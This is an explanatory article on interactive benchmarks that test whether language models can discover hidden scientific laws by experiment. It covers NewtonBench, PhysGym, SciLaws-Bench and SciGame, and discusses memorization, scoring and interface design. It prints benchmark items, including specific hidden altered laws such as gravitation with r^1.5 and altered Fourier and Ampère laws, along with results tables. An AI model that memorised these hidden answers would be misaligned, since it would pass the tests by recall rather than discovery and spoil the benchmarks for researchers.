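# Interactive law-discovery benchmarks for language models: what they measure and what they miss

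## What a law-discovery benchmark is

An interactive law-discovery benchmark tests whether a language model can work out a scientific law by experiment. The designer writes an equation into a simulator and hides it from the model. The model chooses settings for the simulated system and reads the resulting measurements. After a limited number of trials, it submits its proposed equation for the system, and a scoring procedure compares this with the original.

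Researchers treat scores on these benchmarks as evidence of the extent to which AI systems can do science. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters twelve laws of physics and hides the altered versions in simulators. It appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, and later projects have reused its tasks.

### One episode, part by part

The equation inside the simulator is a variant of Newton's law of gravitation:

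F = G′ · m₁ · m₂ / r^1.5

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G′ is a constant. Newton's law has r² in the denominator. The equation above is the *hidden law*, the rule that generates the simulator's outputs and that the model must recover. The simulator, called the *oracle*, takes two masses and a distance and returns only the force given by the hidden law. Each set of inputs is a *query*.

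Zheng and colleagues print a transcript of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, working on this task. Its data included two queries with both masses set to 2. The oracle returned a force of 3.337 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 4 and 1.180 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 8, so doubling the distance divided the force by 2.83. If force falls off as some power p of distance, doubling the distance divides it by 2^p, so p = 1.5. The measurements had no noise, so these two queries are enough to determine the exponent for any law of that form.

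Under an inverse-square law, the force at distance 4 would be four times the force at distance 8. An inverse-square law fitted to the measurement at distance 4 predicts a force of 0.834 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 8, which is 29% below the force the oracle returned. GPT-4.1 submitted the inverse-square law despite this mismatch.

A *submission* in NewtonBench is a short Python function that takes the input variables and returns a prediction. Sending it ends the episode. The *scorer* then compares the function with the hidden law. The main score, symbolic accuracy, is the share of tasks in which the two formulas match, ignoring differences in algebraic form and in the values of constants. A second language model judges whether they match. GPT-4.1 failed the task because its exponent was wrong, but it would not have failed for a wrong value of G′ alone.

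The remaining part is the *budget*, the amount of experimenting the model may do before it must answer. NewtonBench allows up to 200 queries, in 10 rounds of up to 20 each. No model that Zheng and colleagues tested averaged more than about 110 queries per task in any group of tasks, and the models that made the most queries were not the most successful. In the easiest group, which includes the gravitation task, GPT-4.1 made about 105 queries per task and solved 16.7% of the tasks, while GPT-5 made about 24 and solved 90.3%.

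GPT-4.1 may have ignored its own data because of its *prior*, meaning what it already believed about gravity from training. The prompt warns that physics in the simulated universe may differ from ours, but that may not be enough to override a formula that every textbook repeats. In another transcript in the paper, on heat transfer, a model submits the textbook equation because it is "the most straightforward and universally recognized form of this law". Weak arithmetic could also explain the failure. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a tool for running Python code, its success in the easiest group rose from 16.7% to 52.1%, so a good part of its trouble was probably in calculating with the numbers, and it may have submitted a remembered formula when the calculation failed. Newer models seldom fail at this level. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*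 (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, solved 94.4% of the easiest group of NewtonBench tasks.

Both masses are 2 in those two queries, and because 2 × 2 = 2 + 2, the product of the masses can't be distinguished from their sum. NewtonBench contains two laws that differ in just this way, one with (m₁m₂)² over r^1.5 and one with (m₁ + m₂)² over r^1.5. With equal constants and both masses at 2, they give the same force at every distance, so a model that used all 200 queries to vary only the distance could not tell them apart. Changing the masses to 1 and 3 separates them, because the force drops to 9/16 of its former value under the product law and stays the same under the sum law.

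### NewtonBench's formal set-up

Zheng and colleagues represent each equation as an expression tree. The leaves hold variables and constants, and every other node holds an operator from a list of 14 (arithmetic, powers, square roots, exponentials, logarithms, and the trigonometric functions with their inverses). A program evaluates the equation from the leaves up to the root. For the gravitation task, the root is a division. Its left branch multiplies G′, m₁ and m₂, and its right branch raises r to the power 1.5. The tree makes alterations easy to define, since changing one leaf from 2 to 1.5 turns Newton's law into the hidden one.

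The designers combine equations into an ordered list f₁, f₂, …, f_k, which they call a model system. Each equation can use the quantities that the language model sets and the outputs of earlier equations. The oracle returns some or all of the outputs. The designers hide one equation, the target, and describe the others, the assisting equations, in the prompt.

In the simplest setting, the list contains only the target, and the oracle returns the hidden law's own output, as it did for gravitation. A task from acoustics chains two equations. The simulator sends a sound pulse through a gas toward a wall and times the echo. The model sets the distance d to the wall, along with the temperature, the molar mass and the adiabatic index of the gas (a number describing how it responds to compression). The hidden equation f₁ turns the three gas properties into a speed of sound v. The assisting equation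 f₂ turns v into the echo time, t = 2d/v. The oracle returns only t, but the model is given f₂, so it can compute v = 2d/t after each query and study the law for v as though the oracle had returned v directly. Longer chains make the hidden law's output harder to recover, so NewtonBench uses them to raise difficulty without changing the law.

Each of the 12 textbook laws has three lines of alteration, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version, which gives 9 altered laws per original and 108 in total. Zheng and colleagues place every altered law in three settings (alone, in a simple system and in a complex system), for a total of 324 tasks.

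Other benchmarks have the same parts, which Yu and colleagues formalize as follows. An experiment x produces an outcome y, drawn at random from a distribution that depends on x and a hidden mechanism f*. The episode ends with a final hypothesis ĥ after at most B experiments, and the aim is to minimize the expected error δ(ĥ, f*). In the gravitation task, x is two masses and a distance, y is a noiseless force, and δ can be 0 for a matching formula and 1 otherwise. In DiscoverPhysics, another benchmark that Yu and colleagues use, y is a set of noisy particle paths in a world with unfamiliar laws of motion. In ActiveSciBench-Chem, y is the initial rate of an enzyme reaction, and x has seven components, including temperature and acidity.

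A query can also be richer than a list of numbers. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) defines an experiment as a starting state, a rule for choosing the inputs over time and an optional change to the system's parameters. The oracle returns a whole recording, but the learner can run only a few experiments. In a blood glucose task, for example, it starts with two and may run four more.

### Fixed tables and chosen experiments

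The older way to test law discovery is symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a table of data. *AI Feynman* (2020), by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, set a well-known standard. Given tables generated from 100 equations in Richard Feynman's physics lectures, the program recovered all 100 equations. *LLM-SRBench* (2025), by Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, brought the format to language models with 239 problems built to be harder to answer from memory than the familiar equations in earlier tests. In both cases, the table is complete before the solver starts work.

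How much does the freedom to choose experiments add? For a simple law with exact data, surprisingly little. Suppose the solver knows that the force has the form G′ · m₁^a · m₂^b / r^p. Taking logarithms gives

log F = log G′ + a·log m₁ + b·log m₂ − p·log r,

a linear equation in four unknowns. Four rows of a table settle all four, unless the rows happen to line up badly. Choice starts to pay when they do line up badly. If the two masses are equal in every row, the table determines a + b and says nothing about a and b separately, and a solver with a fixed table can do nothing about it. A solver with an oracle can change one mass and leave the other alone.

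Murphy argues more generally that when a system has unmeasured internal variables, passive data typically fit several models of it. An intervention (disturbing the system and watching its response) can distinguish these models.

Letting the model choose which data to collect makes its score harder to interpret, however. Failure on a fixed table is a failure of inference, but a model that fails an interactive task may have reasoned badly from good data or soundly from data that could not have identified the law. The final score is the same in both cases.

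The two formats also overlap more than their names suggest. With 200 exact queries and a code tool, a model can build a table and run a curve-fitting routine on it. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, one of their stronger models, used code to fit functions much more than GPT-4.1 did. Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), who include NewtonBench in their test suite in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, note that the relevant variables in each task are already known to the model. NewtonBench in its simplest setting is therefore fairly close to symbolic regression on a table whose inputs the solver chooses. The systems with assisting equations are less similar to symbolic regression.

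### Asking for a value and asking for a verdict

Dana Angluin's paper *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) studies what a learner can achieve with different kinds of question, including membership queries and equivalence queries, a distinction that benchmark descriptions often leave out. The learner tries to identify an unknown set. In a membership query, the learner names one item and is told whether it belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete hypothesis, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, which is an item that the hypothesis classifies wrongly.

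Equivalence queries can be far more powerful than membership queries. If the unknown set contains exactly one of a million items, a learner with membership queries may need 999,999 queries to identify that item. A learner that can propose the empty set in an equivalence query gets the item back as a counterexample on its first try.

In NewtonBench, the model names a point and receives the value there, which is the numerical counterpart of a membership query. The final submission resembles an equivalence query, but the model can make only one, and the episode ends before it could use a verdict. The benchmarks that Yu and colleagues use are the same in this respect. The mechanism stays hidden throughout, so the model has to judge its hypotheses by its own experiments.

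A model in this position has to look for its own counterexamples. The two earlier gravitation measurements fit F = G′m₁m₂/r^1.5, but with the masses fixed at 2 they also fit a/r + b/r², with a = 5.53 × 10⁻⁵ and b = 31.26 × 10⁻⁵. At distance 16 the power law predicts 4.17 × 10⁻⁶ and the sum predicts 4.68 × 10⁻⁶, so one more query there rules one of them out. If a hypothesis is wrong on a fraction ε of the possible inputs, n randomly chosen queries all miss the error with probability (1 − ε)^n. For a law that is wrong on 1% of inputs, 200 random queries miss the error about 13% of the time. GPT-4.1's inverse-square law was much easier to refute. Once its constant matches the force at one distance, it gives the wrong force at every other distance, so a measurement at any other distance would have shown the error.

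Zheng and colleagues prove that value queries are enough in principle. They first work backward through the assisting equations, as in the echo example, to recover the target's output from what the oracle returns. They then assume a finite list of candidate formulas and a finite set of test inputs on which no two candidates can give the same results, whatever their constants. Querying those inputs leaves one candidate. The proof requires noise-free data. It also does not specify how many test inputs are needed, so it does not establish that 200 queries suffice for any particular task.

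If the model can submit repeatedly and is told each time whether it was right, the benchmark includes equivalence queries, though only the weak kind without counterexamples. The model could then try plausible alterations until one passed. Scores from this version are not comparable with scores from a version that allows a single submission without feedback.

### People and a programmable toy

Psychologists ran this kind of test on people long before anyone ran it on language models. In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar gave adults a toy tank called BigTrak, which carries out short programs of commands such as "go forward", "turn" and "fire", typed on a keypad. After the participants had learned the ordinary keys, Klahr and Dunbar asked them to find out what the remaining key, marked RPT for "repeat", did when followed by a number. Participants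 wrote programs and watched the toy run them, thinking aloud throughout.

The toy was the oracle, each program was a query, and the hidden law was that RPT N repeats the last N instructions once. Most people first thought that N was the number of times to repeat something. This was a sensible guess for a key marked "repeat", so prior beliefs influenced people here in a way they had not in Peter Wason's earlier experiments, which used an arbitrary rule about number triples. Some programs could not distinguish this guess from the real law. "Forward 1, RPT 1" moves the toy forward one extra time under either rule, just as two masses of 2 give the same result whether they are added or multiplied. A program of three different instructions followed by RPT 2 gives different results under the two rules.

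Nearly all of the 20 participants in the first experiment found the rule. Klahr and Dunbar classed 7 of them as theorists, who reached the right kind of hypothesis by searching what they already knew and then tested it. The other 13 were experimenters, who found it only after running programs with no definite hypothesis. Participants often kept a hypothesis after the toy had contradicted it, so people make the same mistake as GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, the researchers first asked participants to list possible rules, and these participants needed fewer programs to find the right one.

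Klahr and Dunbar described discovery as a search through two spaces at once, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. They could do this because participants' spoken commentary showed what they believed before and after each run. A benchmark that records only the final formula doesn't capture that information.

### Three questions to ask of any score

Anyone who builds a law-discovery benchmark, or relies on a result from one, has to be clear about what was hidden from the model, what the model was given, and what counted as success. Changing any of these can change the result, even if the model stays the same.

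GPT-4.1's gravitation episode shows why the first question matters. If the simulator had used Newton's actual law, the same formula would have counted as a success, and a reader of the score would have credited the model with a discovery.

Results depend as much on what the model is given. On NewtonBench's hard laws, GPT-5 succeeded in 87.5% of tasks when the oracle returned the law's own output, but in 40.3% when the same laws were part of complex systems. "GPT-5 recovers hard altered laws" is therefore a fair summary of only the first result.

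The last question is the easiest to overlook, because a word like "accuracy" covers several criteria. Murphy reports a chemistry task in which the true reaction rate depends on only two of seven inputs, the amount of enzyme and the concentration of the substance it acts on. The method of Kabra and colleagues returned a formula containing all seven, with the five irrelevant ones raised to small powers. The formula's predictions were well within the error threshold for a pass, but it did not match the hidden equation.

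## Choosing a hidden law that cannot be recalled

A benchmark needs a hidden law that resembles science but that the model has not memorized, so that recall is not mistaken for discovery. Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off between scientific relevance, how many problems can be produced, and resistance to memorization. Few real laws are obscure enough to be hard to recall, and equations generated by a program, though unlimited in number, describe nothing in nature. LLM-SRBench rewrites 111 familiar equations in unfamiliar algebraic forms, but a model may still recognize the original and rearrange it.

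### How much models remember

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, measured recall directly. Their benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, has 118 problems from the research literature of six disciplines, and each problem has at least one published formula. They gave fourteen models the name of the quantity to predict and a list of the input variables with units, descriptions and typical ranges, but no data. They asked each model for the standard formula five times and counted it as recalled if at least three answers had the same structure as the best published formula, whatever the coefficients.

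All fourteen models recalled 11 of the 118 formulas, some but not all models recalled another 61, and no model recalled the remaining 46. The 11 that every model recalled include the Beer–Lambert law of light absorption and the Gutenberg–Richter law of earthquake frequency. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most formulas, 44.1%, and GPT-4o-mini the fewest, 15.3%.

Language models recall textbook physics equations much more often than the laws in SciLaws-Bench. When Huang and colleagues ran the same audit on the AI Feynman equations, ten OpenAI models recalled 58.8% of them on average, and GPT-6 recalled 76.0%. The average for SciLaws-Bench was 28.3%.

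An audit like this takes five short prompts per problem, so any benchmark builder can run one, but it probably understates recall. A model that writes the right formula twice in five tries counts as not recalling it, and a model that can't produce a formula without data may recognize it after seeing a few measurements.

### Removing the names

The easiest defense is to keep the law unchanged and hide its physical context. Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *PHYSGYM*, turned 97 physics problems with known solutions into simulators. At Level 1, the model gets the full problem text and descriptions of all the variables. Level 2 removes the problem text, Level 3 also removes the descriptions, and Level 4 replaces variable names such as m and v with var_1 and var_2. The equation is the same at every level, and the model can run up to 100 experiments.

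| Success rate (%) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 49.5 | 36.1 | 30.9 |
| o4-mini | 62.9 | 41.2 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7 | 20.6 | 21.6 | 12.4 |

These models date from the first half of 2025, so their levels of success are out of date, but the pattern is still useful. Each model's success falls by about half when the words are removed. At Level 1, a model can derive the answer from the problem text, so the experiments are optional. In its successful runs, o4-mini made about 7 experiments at Level 1 and 20 at Level 4.

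Chen and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than Flash. It clearly beat Flash at Levels 1 and 2 but was about equal to it at Levels 3 and 4. Its advantage was in using the text, which would have looked like better law discovery if only Level 1 had been tested.

Removing words also removes some information that a scientist would legitimately have. In one problem, light strikes a mirror already moving close to the speed of light, and the model has to find the mirror's final speed. The answer depends on 2E/mc², where E is the energy of the light, m is the mass of the mirror and c is the speed of light. A million joules of light would change the speed of a 1-kilogram mirror at rest by only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the speed of light. To see a substantial effect, the model has to try energies near 10¹⁶ joules. At Level 2, Gemini chose energies far too small, so the final speed equaled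 the initial speed in every measurement. No model solved this problem without the full text. On problems with ten or more variables, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also succeeded only at Level 1.

Physical context can also mislead models. In a problem about electric charge on a plane, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at Level 3, where the variables were still called ε₀, E₀, a and r, but found the law at Level 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini solved another problem, about a charge in a rotating tube, only at Levels 3 and 4. Chen and colleagues attribute these results to the models' preconceptions about the physical quantities, which influenced the experiments they chose.

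So the drop from Level 1 to Level 4 combines the loss of recall, derivation and guidance about where to measure, offset by any gain from removing a misleading name. Making the variables anonymous also doesn't make a law new. If var_1 falls by a factor of four whenever var_2 doubles, most models will propose an inverse-square law.

### Altering a known law

NewtonBench changes a textbook law but keeps its names. Zheng and colleagues call this a metaphysical shift. They make it through mutations, each of which replaces one operator or number in the law's expression tree. One or two mutations give an easy version, one or two more give a medium version, and another one or two give a hard version.

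Ampère's law for the force between two parallel wires shows how a chain develops. The textbook force is K·I₁I₂/r, where I₁ and I₂ are the currents and r is the distance between the wires.

- Easy: K′(I₁I₂)²/r
- Medium: K′(I₁I₂)²·r
- Hard: K′(I₁ − I₂)²·r

In NewtonBench's Ampère chain, the easy version changes an exponent, the medium version turns a division into a multiplication, and the hard version turns a multiplication into a subtraction. The benchmark therefore changes how the variables combine, not only the parameters. A reader could miss this because Huang and colleagues illustrate the benchmark only with a changed exponent, the gravitation law with r^1.5.

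Three co-authors chose the mutations by hand under four rules. A mutation may not introduce a new variable, must make the equation more complex, may not undo the previous mutation, and may not be part of a sequence that a single mutation could replace. Zheng and colleagues did not always follow the rule on complexity. For example, one easy gravitation law, G′m₁/r², is the textbook law with a mass deleted.

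Deletions and small changes may also turn the original law into another known law. The Bose–Einstein distribution gives the average number of particles such as photons in a state, and its denominator ends in −1. One easy version changes this to +1, which produces the Fermi–Dirac distribution, the textbook law for particles such as electrons. Another easy version removes the adiabatic index from the speed of sound in a gas. Apart from the value of the constant, the result is the formula Newton derived before Laplace corrected it. A model could recall either formula, so a builder who generates mutations should compare them with other textbook laws as well as with the original.

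The chains also mix unfamiliarity with complexity, because a hard law is further from the textbook than an easy one and usually more complicated too, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. When the oracle returned the law's own output, o4-mini solved 91.0% of the easy laws and 47.2% of the hard ones. These results don't show how much of the drop came from unfamiliarity and how much from complexity.

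### Adding terms to a published formula

SciLaws-Parallel, the interactive half of SciLaws-Bench, stays closer to current research. For each of the 118 problems, Huang and colleagues start from a published formula, and several AI agents propose structural variants of it. A screening step removes variants that fail to run, fit the real data badly or violate the problem's scientific constraints. A judge model then picks one of the rest for its simplicity, plausibility and consistency with the source. In one problem, the published formula predicts how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake, and the variant adds a term for the energy the rock absorbs along the way.

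The simulator takes its coefficients from a fit to the real measurements. For noise, the builders resample the residuals from that fit and shrink them where they would obscure the law. The model gets the scientific context and variable names but no starting data.

The score has five levels. A submission earns 0.5 for the published form, 0.75 for the published form with most of the added terms, and 1 for the complete hidden law. Huang and colleagues could therefore use the recall audit to check how much memory helps at each level. Models reached at least the published form in 92% of runs on the 11 problems whose formula every model had recalled, and in 61% of runs on the 46 whose formula no model had recalled. They recovered the full law in between 12% and 13% of runs in every group. On the Beer–Lambert problem, all fourteen models found the published form, but none found the full law.

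This is good evidence that remembering the old formula doesn't reveal the new one. It also means that the average score is a poor measure of discovery, because a remembered formula earns half a point. The full-recovery rate is the better figure to quote. GPT-4o-mini averaged 33.5% without fully recovering any law. GPT-6 fully recovered 42% of the laws, and 39% in the group that no model had recalled.

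The audit covered the published formulas but not the hidden variants, which a judge had selected for plausibility. Many seismologists already include an absorption term in their formulas, so a model could add one from general knowledge. In the Beer–Lambert case, the fourteen models may have stopped at the familiar form, or the added term may have been too small to detect through the noise. A benchmark builder can check by using the whole query budget on well-spread queries and testing whether the published form fits the results as well as the hidden law does.

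### Using laws newer than the model

A model can't have memorized a relation that nobody had published when its training data ended. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this principle for one of its two collections, Temporal, which has 24 relations from 23 journal papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026. A paper qualifies only if its first preprint also appeared after the cutoff date of the model under test. One language model extracts each relation and another checks it against the paper. The other collection, Historical, has 20 classical laws, such as those of the pendulum and the electric circuit.

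Zhao and colleagues include a condition in which the model gets the task description but no measurements. On the classical laws, GPT-5.5 made predictions within the permitted error in 60.0% of its runs. On the Temporal relations, none of the nine models produced an exact law in this condition, but GPT-6 Astra made sufficiently accurate predictions in 23.6% of its runs. Some of these new relations apply old theory to a new material. The formula for light reflected from a thin film of tin sulfide, for example, rests on nineteenth-century optics, and a strong model can work out much of it from the description.

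A run in which the model takes no measurements is a more direct check than the recall audit, because it uses the hidden law itself. If the model still succeeds, its success comes from something other than experiment. Every benchmark could include such a run with little extra work.

A new relation is not necessarily interesting. Davemaoite, a mineral of the Earth's lower mantle, changes its crystal structure at the temperature T = 533 + 2.4P, with T in kelvins and the pressure P in gigapascals. No model could have memorized those numbers, but a model can determine them from two measurements if it guesses that the relation is linear.

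The collection also goes out of date. GPT-6 Astra's reported cutoff is 30 April 2026, the day the window opens, and testing any model with training data from that autumn will require new problems. Zhao and colleagues can rerun their pipeline with later dates, but the next model will be tested on different problems. They also rely on the cutoff dates that companies report.

### Do familiar laws get in the way?

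Zhao and colleagues pair each relation in both collections with an altered version. The two simulators have the same inputs, ranges and outputs, and differ only in the law. The researchers conclude that familiar priors hurt once the law has changed, and their main comparison seems to support this. With four preset measurements and no candidate formulas, models found the exact classical law in 52.4% of runs on average, according to the paper's table (the text gives 58.6%), while all nine models scored zero on the altered versions.

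But the alterations also make the laws more complicated. A pendulum's period depends on the square root of its length. The altered version is listed as adding a dependence on the mass of the bob, a further exponent of 1.2 and an interaction between length and mass. Four measurements are enough to confirm a law the model already knows, but not to work out one with several new parts. The zero could come from the prior, the complexity or the shortage of data.

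Zhao and colleagues' other results help to separate these explanations. In a setting they call Identification, the model receives a formula that blends the two laws,

(1 − s) × original + s × altered,

and has to determine whether s is 0 or 1. The formula is equally long in both cases, so complexity matters much less. The figures below are for the classical laws with four preset measurements, and a success requires the exact expression.

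| Success rate (%) | Blend given: original | Blend given: altered | No formula: original | No formula: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3 | 96.7 | 65.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 63.3 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7 | 88.3 | 66.7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.3 | 85.0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 91.7 | 48.3 | 53.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.0 | 40.0 | 55.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 81.7 | 38.3 | 48.3 | 0 |
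| K2-Horizon-375B | 78.3 | 36.7 | 41.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 36.7 | 1.7 | 18.3 | 0 |

The top three models accept the altered law about as readily as the original, while the bottom five accept it less readily. The claim seems right for those five, but a model that cannot do the arithmetic and falls back on the familiar law would produce the same numbers.

GPT-6 Astra's results are the strongest evidence against a general version of the claim. When it chose its own experiments and had no formula to start from, its predictions for the altered classical laws were within tolerance in 95.0% of runs. Zhao and colleagues had checked that the original law fails this test in every altered world, so the model must have abandoned the familiar law in those runs. It wrote the exact altered expression in only 1.7% of runs, but a persistent prior for the familiar law doesn't explain that remaining difficulty.

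Results on the Temporal collection support the same conclusion. The models have no memorized relation to overcome there, yet alteration still roughly halves the average success rate with four preset measurements, from 17.0% to 8.6%. This is because alteration can make a relation harder to find regardless of the model's prior knowledge. In the davemaoite relation, for example, it replaces P with 36 + (P − 36)²/88, which turns a straight line into a parabola that is harder to find. The two agree at both ends of the permitted range, 36 and 124 gigapascals, but at 80 gigapascals the line gives 725 kelvins and the parabola about 672.

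A builder could measure the effect of priors by combining this design with PhysGym's. The model would be tested on the same altered law twice, once with its physical names and once with anonymous ones. Both versions would be equally complex, but only the named one would conflict with what the model remembers. Repeating both tests with the original law would show how much the names help in general, and the difference between the two comparisons would be the effect of the conflict.

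### When an altered law stops making sense

Zheng and colleagues describe their altered laws as "dimensionally coherent by construction", meaning that the units on the two sides of each equation agree. They achieve this by changing the units of the constant. If r² becomes r^1.5 in the law of gravitation, G′ has different units from G, so the force is still in newtons. This works for any law that is a product of powers.

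It fails for many sums. Fourier's law gives the heat flowing through a slab as Q = kAΔT/d, where A is the area, ΔT is the temperature difference and d is the thickness. One medium version is

Q = k′(A + ΔT)/d²,

which adds an area to a temperature. No choice of units for k′ can repair this, because k′ multiplies the whole sum. The law even makes different physical predictions in different units. Take a slab of 1 square meter with a temperature difference of 1 kelvin. In meters, doubling the area raises A + ΔT from 2 to 3, so the heat flow rises by half. In centimeters, it raises A + ΔT from 10,001 to 20,001, so the heat flow almost exactly doubles.

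All six medium and hard versions of Fourier's law contain a sum of this kind. The six medium and hard versions of the radioactive decay law have a similar problem, because the exponent contains +√t with no constant to cancel the units of time. In these versions, the number of atoms also grows over time. Zheng and colleagues concede that some of their laws may be physically implausible but defend them as stress tests of reasoning.

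That defense is reasonable for a test of inference from numbers, since the simulator can compute A + ΔT. The incoherence did not obviously stop the models either. In the simplest setting, they averaged 58.1% on Fourier's law, close to their 60.4% on the speed of sound, the easiest of the twelve. But a physicist would rule out A + ΔT before taking any measurements, and a model that does the same is at a disadvantage here. That weakens any claim that a high score reflects scientific reasoning.

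A simple fix is to divide each input by a reference value, as SciGame's classical laws mostly do. The pendulum's length, for example, enters as L/(1 m), a pure number, so Zhao and colleagues can change exponents without making the units inconsistent. Written this way, the altered Fourier law would be k′(A/A₀ + ΔT/T₀)/(d/d₀)², where A₀, T₀ and d₀ are fixed reference values. This form is as unfamiliar as the original altered law, but its predictions no longer depend on whether the builder measures in meters or centimeters.

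## Deciding what the model is told and allowed to measure

After hiding a law, the builder has to write the task description and decide which inputs the model can set and which readings it gets back. The model doesn't have to discover anything that this interface supplies. For example, a model that succeeds at NewtonBench's gravitation task has found a formula, but it didn't have to work out that two masses and a distance belong in it.

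### BACON and Kepler's third law

This problem is older than language models. *Scientific Discovery* (1987), by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow, describes BACON, a series of programs that searched tables of numbers for combinations that stayed constant. If two quantities rose together, BACON tried their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it tried their product.

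These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to orbit it (P). The table uses modern values, with D in multiples of the Earth's distance and P in years.

| | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

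D and P rise together, so the program forms the ratio D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two terms and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that people had already done most of the work by choosing BACON's variables. BACON received only a distance and a period for each planet. Kepler started from records of where the planets appeared in the sky, as seen from a moving Earth, and could not be sure that distance and period were the quantities to compare. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter doubted that he would have needed thirteen years if someone had given him those numbers and asked for an equation.

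A later version of BACON could introduce a quantity that was not in its data table, such as a property of each wire that explains why different wires carry different currents from the same battery. But people still decided that the program should compare wires and record currents.

The objection limits what a success by a program like BACON shows, though the program can still be useful, since a scientist who knows which quantities matter may need the formula. The severity of the limit depends on how much the interface reveals, which varies widely among recent benchmarks.

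### Relevant inputs among irrelevant ones

The smallest change from BACON's setup is to include inputs that have no effect. NewtonBench does this in 9 of the 108 altered laws that Zheng and colleagues list, where the irrelevant input is a mass, a current or the adiabatic index of a gas. The prompt includes a warning that this can happen.

The datasets in *LLM-AutoSciLab* regularly require the model to work out which inputs matter. ActiveSciBench-Chem has 57 tasks about enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. In every task, the model can set the same seven inputs: the concentrations of the substrate (the substance the enzyme acts on), an inhibitor, a second substrate and the product, plus the amount of enzyme, the temperature and the acidity. The oracle returns the initial reaction rate and some related readings. The model isn't told which inputs appear in the hidden law, and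 there are 127 possible combinations.

Ruling out an input is harder than it sounds, because its effect may depend on the others. In the simplest textbook law, the rate is V·S/(K + S), where S is the substrate concentration and V and K are constants. A competitive inhibitor at concentration I changes this to

rate = V·S / (K·(1 + I/Kᵢ) + S),

where Kᵢ is another constant. Let all three constants be 1. At S = 100, raising I from 0 to 1 lowers the rate from 0.990 to 0.980, which is easy to dismiss. At S = 1, the same change lowers it from 0.500 to 0.333. A model that tests the inhibitor only with plenty of substrate may therefore wrongly leave it out.

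GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, solved none of these tasks on its own, with or without a Python tool. It usually submitted a textbook formula without testing which inputs mattered. The paper's system has GPT-4o-mini propose rival formulas, then chooses experiments for which those formulas predict different results. The system solved 35.1% of the tasks, compared with 67.6% on NewtonBench. The need to find the relevant variables may explain some of that gap, but the laws and query budgets also differ.

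The paper compares its system with Bayesian experimental design, a statistical method for choosing informative experiments, which scored 31.6%. The two scores don't seem to cover the same tasks. The system's percentages correspond to 20 successes in 57 tasks, 21 of them hard, while the statistical method's fit 12 successes in 38 tasks, 3 of them hard. By these counts, the system solved 11 of 36 easy and medium tasks, and the statistical method solved 12 of 35. Any advantage for the system therefore comes from the hard tasks, where the statistical method has too few attempts for a reliable comparison.

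In the companion dataset, ActiveSciBench-GRN, the model is told which genes are in a network and has to find out which ones activate or repress which others by disturbing some and observing the rest. The system recovered the whole network in 31.1% of the 45 tasks.

### A law inside a larger system

NewtonBench's system tasks hide the quantity that the law describes. In the echo task, for example, the model sees only t = 2d/v and has to find the law for v. One of the easy altered laws is

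v = √(γR′T²/M),

where γ is the adiabatic index, T the temperature, M the molar mass and R′ a constant. Substituting this into the echo formula gives

t = (2d/T) · √(M/(γR′)).

Suppose the model doubles T and keeps everything else fixed. The echo time halves, so the speed v must have doubled, and v is proportional to T. Under the textbook law, v is proportional to √T, and the echo time would have fallen only by a factor of 1.41. Next, the model quadruples M. The echo time doubles, so v is proportional to 1/√M. Each test takes one more step of arithmetic than reading v directly.

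The hard law in the same chain is v = √(e^γ R′T²/M^1.5). Between γ = 1.3 and γ = 1.7, roughly the range for common gases, the speed rises by 22%. A formula that makes speed proportional to γ^0.75 instead, scaled to match the law at γ = 1.3, stays within 1% of it over this range. At γ = 10, which no real gas has, the law gives a speed about 17 times higher than that formula does. The prompt encourages a wide range of inputs, but a model that treats the simulated gas as a real one may never try such a value.

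In other systems, the raw readings can be misleading. In one heat-transfer task, the model has to find the heat Q but receives three power readings. It has to add them and multiply the sum by a duration proportional to m·c, where m is the mass and c the specific heat. The hidden law makes Q proportional to m·c^2.5·ΔT, where ΔT is the temperature difference, so the total power is proportional to c^1.5·ΔT and doesn't depend on mass. A model that looks only at the raw readings would wrongly conclude that the heat doesn't depend on mass either.

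The following figures are for the hard laws, from the first version of the paper by Zheng and colleagues (October 2025).

| Success rate on hard laws (%) | Bare equation | Simple system | Complex system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 48.6 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 47.9 | 22.9 | 4.9 |
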